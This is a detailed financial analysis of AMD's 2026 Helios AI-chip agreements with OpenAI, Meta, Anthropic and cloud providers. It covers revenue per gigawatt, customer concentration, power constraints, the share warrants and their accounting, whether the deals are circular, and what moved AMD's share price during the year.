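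| Anthropic | July 22, 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | MI455X | First half of 2027 | "Up to"; only the first gigawatt has a date | First racks online |
| Microsoft | August 4, 2026 | "At scale" | Helios racks | None given | No figure | First racks online |
| HUMAIN | July 23, 2026 | None given | Helios racks | None given | AMD named it as a customer | None reported |

AMD has not disclosed how many racks any of these customers are running.

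### What the customers have signed

AMD (2025) describes the OpenAI deal as a definitive agreement, which is a signed contract rather than a statement of intent. The first gigawatt uses the MI450 series. The other five gigawatts will use later generations of chips, whose performance and price OpenAI could not have known when it signed. OpenAI's first Helios racks were online by early November, as it had planned.

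Meta also has a definitive agreement, which AMD (2026) confirms is for up to six gigawatts. According to AMD, Meta had already used the MI300X, and had then used the MI350 series to train the models that choose posts and ads. Meta also helped develop the Helios rack. Su counted Meta among the customers with racks online, but 박 (2026) cited a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems, which could be online without serving any users.

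Anthropic already runs its Claude models on AMD's MI355X and plans to use Helios for training and inference. Its first gigawatt starts later than OpenAI's or Meta's. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said in AMD's announcement that running on several kinds of hardware lets the company match each job to the right chip. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described Meta's deal as a way to diversify its computing. Both remarks fit a company that wants a second supplier, with no indication that AMD will become the main one.

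Oracle, which rents computing power to other companies, plans to offer what AMD (2025) calls the first publicly available supercluster of MI450-series GPUs. Oracle plans to start with 50,000 GPUs and add more later, but the joint announcement ends with its disclaimer that its product plans are not a commitment to deliver anything. Microsoft will run Helios on its Azure cloud to serve advanced AI models, both its own and its customers'. AMD has listed HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, as a Helios customer.

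"Up to" sets only a maximum. AMD's announcements mention no minimum purchases or cancellation fees for any of the six customers, so it is unclear what a customer would owe if it stopped after the first gigawatt. OpenAI and Meta have a reason to continue, because AMD gave each a warrant that pays off in stages as they buy more.

### Almost none of it was in the second-quarter results

AMD had not shipped any Helios racks by the end of its second quarter, which came more than three weeks before the Anthropic announcement. Some of that quarter's revenue came from these customers' purchases of older products. Meta has bought millions of EPYC processors over the years, and OpenAI has worked with AMD since the MI300X. But those purchases are a weak guide to how quickly customers will take Helios racks, or at what price.

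AMD expects its data center AI revenue to exceed its server CPU revenue for the first time in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). If AMD's other segments stay near their third-quarter level of $4.8 billion, its $17 billion revenue forecast leaves about $12.2 billion for Data Center. AI chips will have to bring in roughly $6 billion of that to exceed server CPU revenue. Some of the AI revenue will still come from the MI350 series.

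### How a gigawatt turns into racks and revenue

The number of racks in a gigawatt is one million kilowatts divided by the power each rack needs. AMD has not published the power needed for a Helios rack, and it is unclear whether its gigawatt figures include cooling. The table uses three possible values for the total power of a 72-GPU rack and assumes that AMD receives $15 billion per gigawatt.

| Power per rack | Racks per gigawatt | GPUs per gigawatt | Revenue per rack | Revenue per GPU |
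|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kW | 5,000 | 360,000 | $3.0 million | $42,000 |
| 250 kW | 4,000 | 288,000 | $3.8 million | $52,000 |
| 300 kW | 3,333 | 240,000 | $4.5 million | $63,000 |

The revenue per GPU includes a share of the revenue from the rack's CPUs and networking. At 250 kilowatts per rack, Oracle's first 50,000 GPUs would fill about 694 racks and draw 174 megawatts. They would bring AMD roughly $2.6 billion.

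The $15 billion estimate comes from Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya, who told Su on the August call that AMD's earlier disclosures implied at least that much per gigawatt. Su neither confirmed nor rejected his number, replying that AMD's earlier figure of "double-digit billions" was still the right range, according to StatementDog. Taken literally, that range runs from $10 billion to $99 billion.

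Two of AMD's earlier statements help narrow down the value of each gigawatt. When AMD announced the OpenAI deal, Hu said it should bring in "tens of billions of dollars". If that means under $100 billion for all six gigawatts, each is worth less than about $17 billion. A month later, Su said the partnership could help AMD bring in more than $100 billion over the next few years, according to CRN's *AMD Notes 'Sharp' Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*. Each gigawatt would be worth more than $17 billion if OpenAI alone paid that much, but the two statements are consistent if part of the $100 billion comes from other customers. A range of $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt therefore seems reasonable, and $15 billion is toward the top of it.

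Revenue per gigawatt will also differ between customers. The smaller GPU that makes up most of Meta's orders should cost less than a full MI455X, but it uses less power, so Meta can fit more of them into a gigawatt. AMD's revenue therefore depends on the price per watt, which it has not disclosed.

The amount of memory in each system also affects AMD's revenue per gigawatt. Arya asked whether the extra HBM in Helios left AMD exposed to rising memory prices. Su said AMD had good visibility into its HBM supply for 2027 and could reduce the memory for customers whose models gain little from it. That would save the customer money but probably lower AMD's revenue per gigawatt.

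### Three gigawatts in 2027

Analysts expect customers to deploy about three gigawatts of AMD's GPUs in 2027. Arya used that number in August, and an analyst asked about it in November. The estimate matches a first gigawatt for each of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but AMD has not published a total for the year. The table shows the revenue under different assumptions.

| Gigawatts delivered in 2027 | At $10 billion each | At $15 billion each | At $20 billion each |
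|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $45 billion | $60 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $60 billion | $80 billion |

The middle case, $45 billion, is 30% more than AMD's total 2025 revenue of $34.6 billion. At 250 kilowatts per rack, AMD and its partners would have to deliver 12,000 racks with 864,000 GPUs and 216,000 Venice CPUs. That is about 33 racks a day for a year, and early production of the racks was slow.

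In August, Cantor analyst C.J. Muse calculated that AMD's forecasts implied Instinct revenue of about $30 billion in 2027. Su told him his number was probably too low. If she was right, the three cases in the table at or below $30 billion are too pessimistic. AMD raised its expectations for 2027 again in November.

Still, $45 billion a year averages $11.25 billion a quarter, almost twice the roughly $6 billion that AMD's forecast implies for the fourth quarter of 2026. Su expects Helios shipments to grow in every quarter of 2027, so much of the revenue would come late in the year.

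AMD's revenue from a deployment can also fall in an earlier year than the deployment itself, because AMD normally records a sale when it delivers the product, and the customer may need weeks or months to install the racks and switch them on. Some equipment switched on in early 2027 will therefore count toward AMD's 2026 revenue, and some of what AMD ships in late 2027 will not run until 2028.

### The user and the payer

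AI laboratories often use chips that other companies have bought. Su said in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would use AMD's GPUs through cloud companies, including hyperscalers and smaller firms.

Suppose OpenAI wants to run its models on another 1,000 Helios racks. A cloud company such as Oracle could order them from a server maker, which buys the chips from AMD. The server maker or the cloud company pays AMD near the start of this process. The cloud company then installs the racks in its data center and charges OpenAI for using them over several years.

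This arrangement protects AMD in the short term. If OpenAI falls behind on its rent, AMD will already have sold the chips, and the cloud company will take the first loss. But the cloud company would then have little reason to order more chips, and other cloud companies that rent to OpenAI would probably become more cautious.

It also makes the agreements hard to add up. Oracle's 50,000 GPUs could serve OpenAI and count toward its six gigawatts, and Microsoft's racks could run another laboratory's models. The 14 gigawatts the three laboratories promised may therefore already include much of what Oracle and Microsoft buy, so adding the cloud companies' orders could count the same racks twice.

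### Dependence on a few buyers

OpenAI and Meta account for 12 of the 14 gigawatts, or 86%. The first phase is more evenly spread, with one gigawatt for each of the three laboratories, but losing any one of them would still cost AMD about $15 billion, or 43% of its 2025 revenue. AMD lists the loss of a significant customer among the risks in its second-quarter results.

In August, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Su how many customers would contribute to the first Helios sales. She said the laboratories would buy through several cloud companies and many other customers wanted Helios at "a more regular scale than gigawatt scale". She expected a good mix of customers by the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. AMD's launch announcement names some of these smaller buyers, including the cloud companies TensorWave, Vultr and Cirrascale.

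The first half of her answer is weaker than it sounds. Selling to five cloud companies instead of one reduces the risk that a single buyer fails to pay, but if all five rent to OpenAI, they depend on the same source of demand. The smaller customers do diversify demand, but it would take many of them to replace an AI lab. A customer that orders 1,000 GPUs needs about 14 racks, so at 250 kilowatts per rack, AMD would need 288 such customers to replace one lost gigawatt.

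AMD has some protection if one laboratory changes its plans. Eastmoney reports that demand for AMD's data center products exceeded supply in November, so AMD could probably sell unwanted MI455X racks to someone else. Meta's custom GPU would be harder to sell elsewhere because AMD designed it for Meta's workloads.

OpenAI and Meta will need chips from the MI500 generation or later for much of their remaining capacity, and either could slow its purchases if those chips disappoint. Su said in November that AMD was working with several leading laboratories to prepare the MI500 for multi-gigawatt deployments. This suggests interest, but AMD has not announced any new orders from this work.

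### Can the customers pay?

A laboratory has to cover more than AMD's share of the cost. A cloud company that pays $15 billion for a gigawatt of equipment would have to charge $3 billion a year to recover it over five years. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $0.5 billion at six cents each. For OpenAI's full six gigawatts, equipment and electricity would come to $21 billion a year, before interest, buildings, staff and the cloud company's profit.

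Meta and Microsoft can pay for much of their equipment from large existing businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors and on continued fast growth in AI revenue. In the OpenAI announcement, AMD listed changes in its partners' business conditions as a risk.

In November, an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and land for the roughly three gigawatts planned for 2027. She said AMD had planned the expansion jointly with its customers and had good visibility into land, power and the rest of the data center infrastructure. The reply that Kovar quotes does not address financing, but Eastmoney's summary of the same call lists funding, power and buildings among the limits on how fast the largest customers can expand.

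AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, one of these customers. If Anthropic takes both gigawatts at $15 billion each, the full investment would equal a sixth of the purchase price. AMD would receive shares in return, which could become very valuable. But if Anthropic got into trouble, AMD could lose both a customer and much of its investment. The full $5 billion would be more than a third of the $13.1 billion AMD had in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

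AMD's warnings to investors suggest that it has taken on other commitments. In February 2026, its list of risks included its ability to meet obligations under "guarantees and other commercial commitments", which were not listed in the OpenAI announcement four months earlier. By July AMD had added leases. AMD did not name the beneficiaries of the guarantees, which are promises to pay if someone else doesn't. If they include companies that buy or rent its GPUs, AMD still bears part of the risk that those companies cannot pay.

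### Power and sites

A gigawatt is about as much power as 800,000 American homes use on average. Before a customer can run a gigawatt of GPUs, someone has to secure land, cooling and a grid connection, and put up the buildings. Any of these steps can take longer than making the chips.

AMD has discussed the availability of power for its chips since its first large agreement. In November 2025, Su said AMD and OpenAI were planning several quarters ahead to ensure there would be enough, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. In August 2026, Schneider asked whether a lack of sites or power could prevent AMD from meeting its 2027 targets. Su said she saw nothing that worried her, but that results could fall within a range, depending on how quickly data center operators could add capacity. By November, she said more specifically that AMD knew which data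 centers and locations its GPUs would go to.

That makes a large mismatch between chips and sites less likely, but a known data center site may still not have power on time. Because Su expects shipments to increase during 2027, even a short delay could move a lot of revenue into 2028. Suppose AMD plans to deliver 0.45, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05 gigawatts in the four quarters of 2027. If every delivery slips by three months, the last quarter's 1.05 gigawatts move into 2028, which would delay almost $16 billion of revenue at $15 billion per gigawatt. Deliveries postponed from late 2026 would replace only part of that.

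AMD would also have to pay for the equipment while it waited. It has to order wafers and memory months ahead, and its inventories grew from about $8.5 billion at the end of June to $11.5 billion at the end of September. AMD said it was building stock for its data center business, which makes sense before a large increase in shipments. If one site is late, AMD may be able to send its standard racks to another customer that is ready, but if many are late at once, the racks will stay in AMD's inventory or its partners' warehouses as the next generation of chips approaches.

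## Why did AMD give customers the right to buy its shares?

AMD wanted OpenAI and Meta to place large orders and keep buying after the first gigawatt of GPUs. It gave each company a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. The customers earn the shares in stages as they take more GPUs. The warrants act as a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for, and at a share price of $600 that discount could be worth as much as the chips.

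AMD's software is weaker than Nvidia's, so it has to offer customers something extra. By offering shares, AMD still receives the full price in cash, which it needs for wafers and memory. A price cut would be simpler, but cutting the price of a product with a 50% gross margin by 20% would reduce the margin to 37.5%, and other customers would ask for the same terms.

### How OpenAI earns its shares

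AMD issued OpenAI's warrant on October 5, 2025, the day the two companies signed their purchase agreement. The terms are in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator. For each portion of the shares, called a tranche, the process has four steps:

1. OpenAI, its affiliates or authorized third parties buy enough GPUs. The first tranche requires the delivery of one gigawatt of the MI450 series, and full vesting requires purchases of six gigawatts.
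2. AMD's share price reaches a target. The targets rise to $600 for the final tranche, and AMD's shares must also meet performance thresholds that AMD has not disclosed. The tranche then vests, which means that OpenAI has earned it.
3. OpenAI meets further technical and commercial conditions. AMD describes these as the milestones needed for deployments at scale.
4. OpenAI buys the shares, at a total cost of $1.6 million for all 160 million. It can also pay by giving up a few of them, about 2,600 at a share price of $613.

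AMD blacked out the size of each tranche, the lower price targets and the technical conditions. The examples below assume six equal tranches of 26.7 million shares, one for each gigawatt.

OpenAI has until October 5, 2030 to earn the right to buy all the shares. If it takes its first gigawatt by the end of 2027, it will then have to buy about 1.8 gigawatts a year to meet that deadline. OpenAI will lose the right to buy any shares it has not earned by then, or sooner if AMD ends the purchase agreement because OpenAI broke it.

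The filing also describes a firmer commitment than AMD's announcement did, because OpenAI is bound to buy the first gigawatt, though not the other five. Purchases by authorized third parties also count, so a cloud company could pay for every chip while OpenAI receives the shares.

### Meta has the same deal, and Anthropic has a different one

Meta's warrant is nearly identical, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026).

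| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | October 5, 2025 | February 23, 2026 |
| Maximum number of shares | 160 million | 160 million |
| Price per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Binding order | First gigawatt | First gigawatt |
| Purchase condition for the first tranche | Delivery of one gigawatt | Shipment of one gigawatt |
| Purchases needed for all the shares | Six gigawatts | Six gigawatts |
| Highest share-price target | $600 | $600 |
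| Further share-performance thresholds | Yes | None disclosed |
| Expires | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 |

Third parties can buy for Meta as well, but only GPUs for Meta's sole benefit count.

AMD has not disclosed a warrant for Anthropic. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists only OpenAI and Meta as warrant holders, although AMD completed it after announcing the Anthropic agreement. The report also mentions new commitments to invest up to $5 billion through 2028. It does not name the recipient, but the amount matches AMD's promised investment in Anthropic. So Anthropic appears to be getting cash in exchange for its own shares, while OpenAI and Meta get AMD's shares for almost nothing.

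### Why $613 released no shares

The final tranche of Meta's warrant requires both a $600 AMD share price and purchases of six gigawatts of GPUs. AMD passed a key threshold in the warrant when its shares rose above $600, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. But when the shares traded at $613.31 on September 21, AMD had only just begun shipping the MI450 series, and neither customer had bought enough GPUs to earn its final tranche, even if every price target had been met.

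It is also unclear whether $613.31 met the target, because AMD has not published how the price is measured. That was a price during the trading day, and contracts of this kind often require an average over several weeks.

The rule matters because AMD's shares have since fallen. Scott (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, valued each full warrant at about $72.6 billion on November 24, which implies a share price of about $454. OpenAI and Meta may already have met the hardest price condition if the shares only had to reach $600 once. But if the shares have to be at $600 when the two companies complete their purchases, the price would have to rise by about a third.

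### What the warrants cost existing shareholders

If one customer exercised its whole warrant, it would receive 160 million new shares, which would raise AMD's share count from 1,632 million to 1,792 million and give the customer 8.9% of the company. Fortune (2026) described Meta's warrant as an option for a 10% stake, which is roughly the 160 million new shares divided by the 1,632 million existing ones.

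| Shares issued | Total shares afterwards | New holders' stake | Value at $613.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tranche of both warrants, if each is a sixth | 1,685 million | 3.2% | $33 billion |
| One full warrant | 1,792 million | 8.9% | $98 billion |
| Both full warrants | 1,952 million | 16.4% | $196 billion |

AMD would receive $3.2 million for all 320 million shares. Someone who owned 1% of AMD before would own 0.84% afterwards. That smaller share would also apply to profit from server CPUs and PC chips unrelated to these deals.

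The $1 trillion market value counts only existing shares. If AMD were worth $1 trillion and both customers received all their shares, each share would be worth about $513 instead of $613. Investors already knew the main terms of both warrants, so the September price probably reflected some of this dilution.

Existing shareholders still benefit if the agreements add enough profit. Issuing 320 million shares increases the share count by 19.6%, so profit has to rise by at least that percentage to keep earnings per share from falling. If AMD would earn $20 billion a year without OpenAI's and Meta's GPU orders, those orders would need to add $3.9 billion a year in profit. Two gigawatts a year at $15 billion per gigawatt would bring in $30 billion in revenue, so a net profit margin of 13% would be enough. AMD's net margin in the second quarter was 20%.

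That gap is comfortable, but it lasts only as long as the orders do. The new shares will still exist after the customers have received the last gigawatt they ordered. For the warrants to pay off in the long run, OpenAI and Meta have to keep buying without further warrants, or other customers have to follow their example.

### How AMD books the cost

The warrants had no effect on AMD's accounts through June 27, 2026, because neither customer had earned any shares. AMD classifies the warrants as liabilities until they qualify as equity.

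Under US accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer normally treats them as a discount. It estimates the award's value on the grant date and deducts that amount from revenue as the customer buys. Share-price targets lower the estimate because the customer may never earn the shares. If the award is a liability, the company revalues it every quarter but records those changes elsewhere in its income statement.

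Suppose one tranche was worth $2 billion when AMD granted it and $16 billion when it vests, and the customer pays $15 billion for that gigawatt. AMD would report $13 billion in revenue. If the award remained a liability throughout, AMD would record the $14 billion increase in its value as a cost outside revenue. Investors who looked only at revenue and gross margin would see a 13% discount, although the customer had received shares worth more than it paid.

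AMD recorded its first cost for the warrants in the third quarter. The non-cash charge was $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share, Colliander (2026) reported in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. It came as AMD began shipping MI450 chips, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

AMD seems to have recorded most of this charge below operating profit, so it barely reduced revenue. Under GAAP, third-quarter operating profit was 21% of revenue and operating expenses were about 33%, which implies a gross margin of 54%. That is two points below the non-GAAP margin, about the same gap as in the second quarter, when there was no warrant charge. Taking $1.1 billion out of revenue or gross profit would have widened the gap by several points.

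The charge is also one of the items AMD excludes from non-GAAP earnings, its preferred profit measure. A cash discount of the same size would have reduced both GAAP and non-GAAP earnings, so giving customers the right to buy shares makes the preferred measure look better. AMD announced in February that Hu expected the Meta agreement to increase non-GAAP earnings per share. Shares issued to customers will eventually lower that figure, but the second-quarter share count included none of them, even in the "diluted" version, which adds shares AMD expects to issue to employees.

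The first charge equals 0.6% of what both warrants would be worth at $613.31 a share, so later charges could be far larger. While the warrants remain liabilities, a higher share price increases the cost of the shares customers are earning, and a sharp fall could produce an accounting gain even in a quarter when AMD's business was doing badly.

### How big is the discount?

OpenAI and AMD agreed to treat the arrangement as "a sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes. Meta's version adds the word "rebate". AMD also wrote in OpenAI's warrant that the warrant was a "material inducement" to sign the purchase agreement. There is little doubt that the warrants are a discount, but the size of the discount is harder to determine.

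At $600 a share, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion. Bank of America estimates a cost of $15 billion per gigawatt, so six gigawatts would cost $90 billion. By that estimate, OpenAI could get back more than the full price of the chips.

But that figure describes the best outcome for AMD's share price, which nobody could count on in October 2025. If AMD and OpenAI had thought OpenAI had a 20% chance of earning the final tranche, worth $16 billion at $600 a share, its expected cost to AMD would have been $3.2 billion, or 21% of the price of a gigawatt. That discount is large but not absurd for a supplier trying to win customers from Nvidia.

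AMD's shareholders also face the full dilution only if their own shares have done very well. At $600, each share would be worth more than four times its price in June 2025. But a price target rewards OpenAI and Meta for any rise in AMD's share price, whatever the cause. Strong server CPU sales, for example, help push up the price and so make it easier for these two GPU customers to earn their shares.

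### Are the deals circular?

A deal is circular when a supplier funds a customer and the money comes back as revenue. The accusation that AMD did this depends on four claims, some stronger than others.

Critics can easily show that AMD gives its customers something valuable in return for orders. The wording of OpenAI's warrant settles that.

Critics also have to show that customers can use the shares to pay for chips. Once OpenAI has bought its shares, it can sell them, subject to securities law and a list of buyers AMD wants to exclude, and could spend the proceeds on more GPUs. But it gets no shares until AMD has delivered a full gigawatt, so it needs money from elsewhere to pay for about the first $15 billion of chips. This part of the critics' argument is much stronger from the second gigawatt on.

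The deals can also raise AMD's share price, which makes further orders more attractive. Fortune reported that AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the Meta announcement. That rise also made OpenAI's existing warrant more valuable.

AMD's sales for the first gigawatt are meaningful evidence of real demand, even though these customers also receive warrants. AMD receives cash for the chips, and the customer or its cloud company also has to pay for buildings and electricity. No sensible buyer would take on those costs for GPUs it did not want just to earn a sixth of a warrant of uncertain value.

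The claim is more convincing for the final gigawatt. Suppose OpenAI has taken five gigawatts and AMD's shares trade at $600. One more gigawatt would cost OpenAI about $15 billion and earn it shares worth $16 billion, so it would have a reason to order the GPUs even if it had little use for them. AMD has not disclosed the deal's technical and commercial conditions, which may prevent this, for instance by requiring OpenAI to put the chips to work. An order for the sixth gigawatt would therefore be weaker evidence of demand than an order for the first.

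AMD's main defense is that customers earn shares only as they buy GPUs, so AMD gives up no shares for orders that never arrive. If OpenAI stops after one gigawatt, it keeps at most the first tranche. AMD also says the warrants align the companies' interests, and this argument has some merit. An OpenAI engineer who fixes a fault in ROCm makes AMD's chips more useful to other customers too, and OpenAI would share in the resulting gains.

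However, this incentive weakens if AMD's share price falls well below the remaining targets, because further purchases may then earn OpenAI and Meta nothing. They could slow their orders, which would probably push the price down further.

### Cash, guarantees and Nvidia

AMD's other support for its customers and partners is closer to circular financing, because it uses AMD's cash or credit. Its $5 billion investment in Anthropic could help pay for AMD's chips. By the end of June, AMD had also guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of commercial partners' data center leases, for terms of up to 15 years. It may receive warrants in return for such guarantees.

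AMD has also agreed to rent computing capacity from cloud companies for several years, and expects to use it or pass it on to others. If those companies buy AMD's chips to provide the capacity, AMD is funding some of its own sales. AMD includes the rent in a $30.3 billion total with wafers and other purchases, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that total is rent.

Nvidia usually invests cash in its customers and receives their shares. In September 2025, two weeks before AMD's deal, it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. That plan was more directly circular than AMD's warrants because OpenAI could have spent Nvidia's cash on Nvidia's chips. AMD now plans to put $1 billion into Meta's share offering, after $3 billion from Nvidia, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*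 (Dina, 2026). These sums are too small to affect Meta's ability to buy chips much. The larger difference is that Nvidia can lose the cash it invested if a customer fails, while AMD's unearned warrant shares lapse. If the customer succeeds, Nvidia's stake gains value, and AMD's shareholders own a smaller part of a company that has sold more chips.

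## What moved AMD's share price in 2026?

AMD's shares rose from about $215 at the start of 2026 to $615.52 at the close on September 21. Nearly all of that gain came between April and June, during a rally that lifted Intel and Micron even more. AMD announced its big AI deals of 2026 either before April or after June.

AMD's shares started 2026 at about $215, based on the 185% gain KSL reported when they stood at $613.31 (613.31 ÷ 2.85 ≈ 215). TechSpot's *AMD just joined the $1 trillion club, beating Intel to the milestone* (2026) gives a starting price of $223.47, probably from the first trading day of January. Yearly gains are normally measured from the last close of December.

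The exact prices in the table come from news reports. Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes, or from AMD's market value and its 1,632 million shares.

| Date | Share price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | about $215 | |
| February 3 | about $241 | Last close before the market reacted to fourth-quarter results |
| February 4 | $200.19 | Shares fell 17% |
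| February 5 | $192.50 | Shares fell again |
| End of March | about $200 | |
| May 22 | about $460 | Market value passed $750 billion |
| June 15 | about $551 | Market value passed $900 billion |
| End of June | about $580 | |
| August 3 | about $485 | |
| August 4 | $518.58 | Second-quarter results came out after the close |
| August 5, before the market opened | $473 | |
| September 14 | about $492 | Start of a five-session rally |
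| September 21 | $615.52 | First close above $1 trillion |

### A crash in February, then the Meta deal

AMD's fourth-quarter results beat analysts' forecasts, and the shares then had their worst day since May 2017, according to Fintool's *AMD Crashes 17% Despite Q4 Beat* (2026). AMD had forecast first-quarter revenue of about $9.8 billion, slightly more than analysts expected but less than the $10.27 billion it had just reported. The results also included $390 million from MI308 chips sold to China, without which Data Center revenue would have missed forecasts.

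The Meta agreement of February 24 lifted the shares 8%, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026) reported. At around $200 a share, an 8% rise added roughly $26 billion to AMD's market value. The deal is worth more than $100 billion in sales, but at a net margin of 20%, those sales would produce only about $20 billion of profit over several years, before the cost of Meta's warrant.

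By the end of March, the price had fallen back to near $200, losing most of its gain from the largest AI contract AMD signed in 2026.

### $615 billion in three months

AMD's shares then nearly tripled in the second quarter, adding $615 billion to the company's market value, according to Quartz (2026). That is about $377 a share, or 94% of the net gain between January and September 21.

The rally began across the chip industry. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks the main chip stocks listed in the US, rose more than 38% in April, its best month since at least October 2000, according to The Standard's *AMD shares hit record high spark global chips rally on AI demand*. Investors were buying chip stocks ahead of results from the hyperscalers. Intel rose 24% in one day in late April, its biggest gain since 1987, according to CNBC's *Nvidia stock closes at record, pushing market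 cap past $5 trillion*.

In May, AMD reported first-quarter revenue growth of 38%, forecast a stronger second quarter and doubled its estimate of the 2030 market for server CPUs. Its shares reached a record early that month. On May 22, Su repeated in an interview that the CPU market would grow 35% a year, and the shares were up nearly 5% that day (Stocktwits, *AMD Soars Past $750B Market Cap For First Time*, 2026). AMD's market value passed $900 billion on June 15 (Jain, *AMD Tops $900B Market Cap For First Time*, 2026). The same day, Nyaga put the share price needed for a $1 trillion valuation at $613 (*AMD stock surge brings $1 trillion status within reach*, 2026).

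The timing suggests that server CPUs contributed more to the rise than the AI agreements did. OpenAI signed in October 2025 and Meta in February 2026, but Anthropic did not sign until July. Investors may have grown more confident during the spring that the earlier agreements would lead to sales, though most of the new information AMD gave them in those months was about CPUs.

### Good news and a falling price in July

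AMD's shares fell by about a sixth between the end of June and August 3, despite several announcements in July. By July 21, news outlets had reported Microsoft's plan to install Helios, and the Anthropic agreement followed on July 22. At its Advancing AI event on July 22 and 23, AMD launched Helios and Venice and forecast a $1.4 trillion accelerator market.

Enthusiasm for chipmakers was cooling at the time because investors had begun to question how much the hyperscalers were spending on AI, KSL reported. Higher oil prices and the prospect of higher interest rates also weighed on the shares. The July announcements may have kept AMD's shares from falling further, but they also made it harder for its next results to satisfy investors. The product event had raised their expectations, according to 杨 in *AMD Q2营收、利润均超预期，Q3指引未满足激进投资者预期，盘后大跌*.

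### Why did the shares fall on August 4?

AMD's second-quarter revenue and earnings beat forecasts, and it predicted third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion, above analysts' average estimate of $12.52 billion. Its shares still fell about 7% in after-hours trading, and later more than 9%, according to *AMD收入展望不及最高预期，盘后跌超9%* (郑, 2026).

AMD's shares had risen 7% during the regular session that day, before the company released its results, so the first after-hours fall only took the price back to about where it had been on August 3. Investors who had bought that afternoon in the hope of a stronger forecast had lost 7%.

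The average forecast understated what investors wanted. Some analysts had hoped for $14 billion. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said in Reuters' *AMD falls as investors seek bigger AI payoff* (2026) that expectations had probably risen after Intel's strong results two weeks earlier, and that professional investors were already fairly bullish. Analysts at TD Cowen called the results "objectively good" but said the shares faced a "very high bar".

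The forecast also implied slower growth. Total revenue would rise 41% from a year earlier, compared with 50% in the second quarter, and the German report *AMD enttäuscht mit Prognose* (2026) noted that the pace would probably ease. If AMD's other segments stayed at their second-quarter level of $4.8 billion, the forecast left about $8.2 billion for Data Center, 88% more than a year earlier. The segment had just grown 107%. Matching that rate would have required $9.0 billion and brought AMD's total revenue to $13.8 billion, close to the $14 billion the most optimistic analysts expected.

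This objection is weaker than it looks, because the forecast was being compared with a stronger quarter in 2025. Data Center revenue jumped 34% between the second and third quarters of that year, when the MI350 series arrived. The August forecast implied quarter-over-quarter growth of about 22%, up from 16% in the second quarter of 2026.

According to StatementDog's summary of the earnings call, AMD said its CPU and GPU businesses would both grow by double-digit percentages in the third quarter and keep growing in the fourth, as CPU supply improved and Helios shipments increased. Su also said that Data Center revenue would more than double in 2027.

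Spending may also explain the fall. Sharma (2026), in *AMD postQ*, attributes it to capital spending of $808 million, when analysts had expected $309 million. The extra $500 million is less than 1% of the roughly $59 billion in market value that a 7% fall wiped out, but it could have mattered as a sign of what Helios will cost. After the results, analysts raised their estimate of AMD's 2026 earnings by 2.3% but cut their estimate of its free cash flow by 13.8%. Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research told SiliconANGLE that the difficulty of building Helios, and the amount of scarce memory it needs, were also weighing on margins.

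After the market closed that evening, Elon Musk said that SpaceX would use only Nvidia's GPUs and called its Vera Rubin "the best architecture". By the next morning AMD's shares were down 8.8%, at $473. Investors were also reacting to AMD's results, so the price does not show how much of the fall Musk caused.

High expectations seem to me the best explanation, since they account for the rise that afternoon as well as the fall that evening.

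### September 21

AMD's shares were at about $492 on September 14, after a worldwide slide in AI stocks. Leaders of AI companies had called for slower development for safety reasons, and investors feared this would reduce demand for chips. AMD then gained about 25% in the five sessions ending September 21, according to Smith (2026), *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time*.

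Most early reports used morning prices, but the gains had grown by the close. The table compares KSL's morning figures with closing figures from Smith, The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) and AP's *Wall Street rallies near a new record after oil prices ease* (2026).

| | Morning | Close |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | up 9.6%, at $613.31 | up 9.95%, at $615.52 |
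| Intel | up 11.8% | up 12.2% |
| Arm | | up 17% |
| Nvidia | | up 2.3% |
| Semiconductor index | up 2.7% | up 4.3% |

At the morning price of $613.31, AMD's 1,632 million shares were worth $1,000.9 billion. Whether AMD had reached $1 trillion at that price depends on the share count. GamesBeat reported a market value of $845.5 billion on August 4, which implies about 1,630 million shares, and on that count the morning value was just under $1 trillion. The price also dipped to $607.24 during the day, which lowered the value to $991 billion. At the closing price of $615.52, AMD was worth more than $1,003 billion on either count.

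Reporters gave several reasons for the rise, but Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, best explains AMD's gain. Muse had reached the top of Apple's list of free downloads, Ruberry reported, and Meta's shares rose 11.4% after the bank Wells Fargo raised its price target for the stock. Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributed the gains in Intel, AMD and Arm to optimism about Muse.

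Investors apparently concluded that if millions of people use agents, those agents will need a lot of CPUs. The three companies that rose most, Intel, Arm and AMD, all sell CPUs or license CPU designs, while Nvidia, which sells far more GPUs than AMD, barely beat the S&P 500's 1.5% gain. AMD may also have benefited because Meta is one of its largest AI customers, and a popular assistant makes Meta more likely to take all the GPUs it has agreed to buy. But that probably wasn't the main reason, since AMD rose less than Intel and Arm, which have no such agreement.

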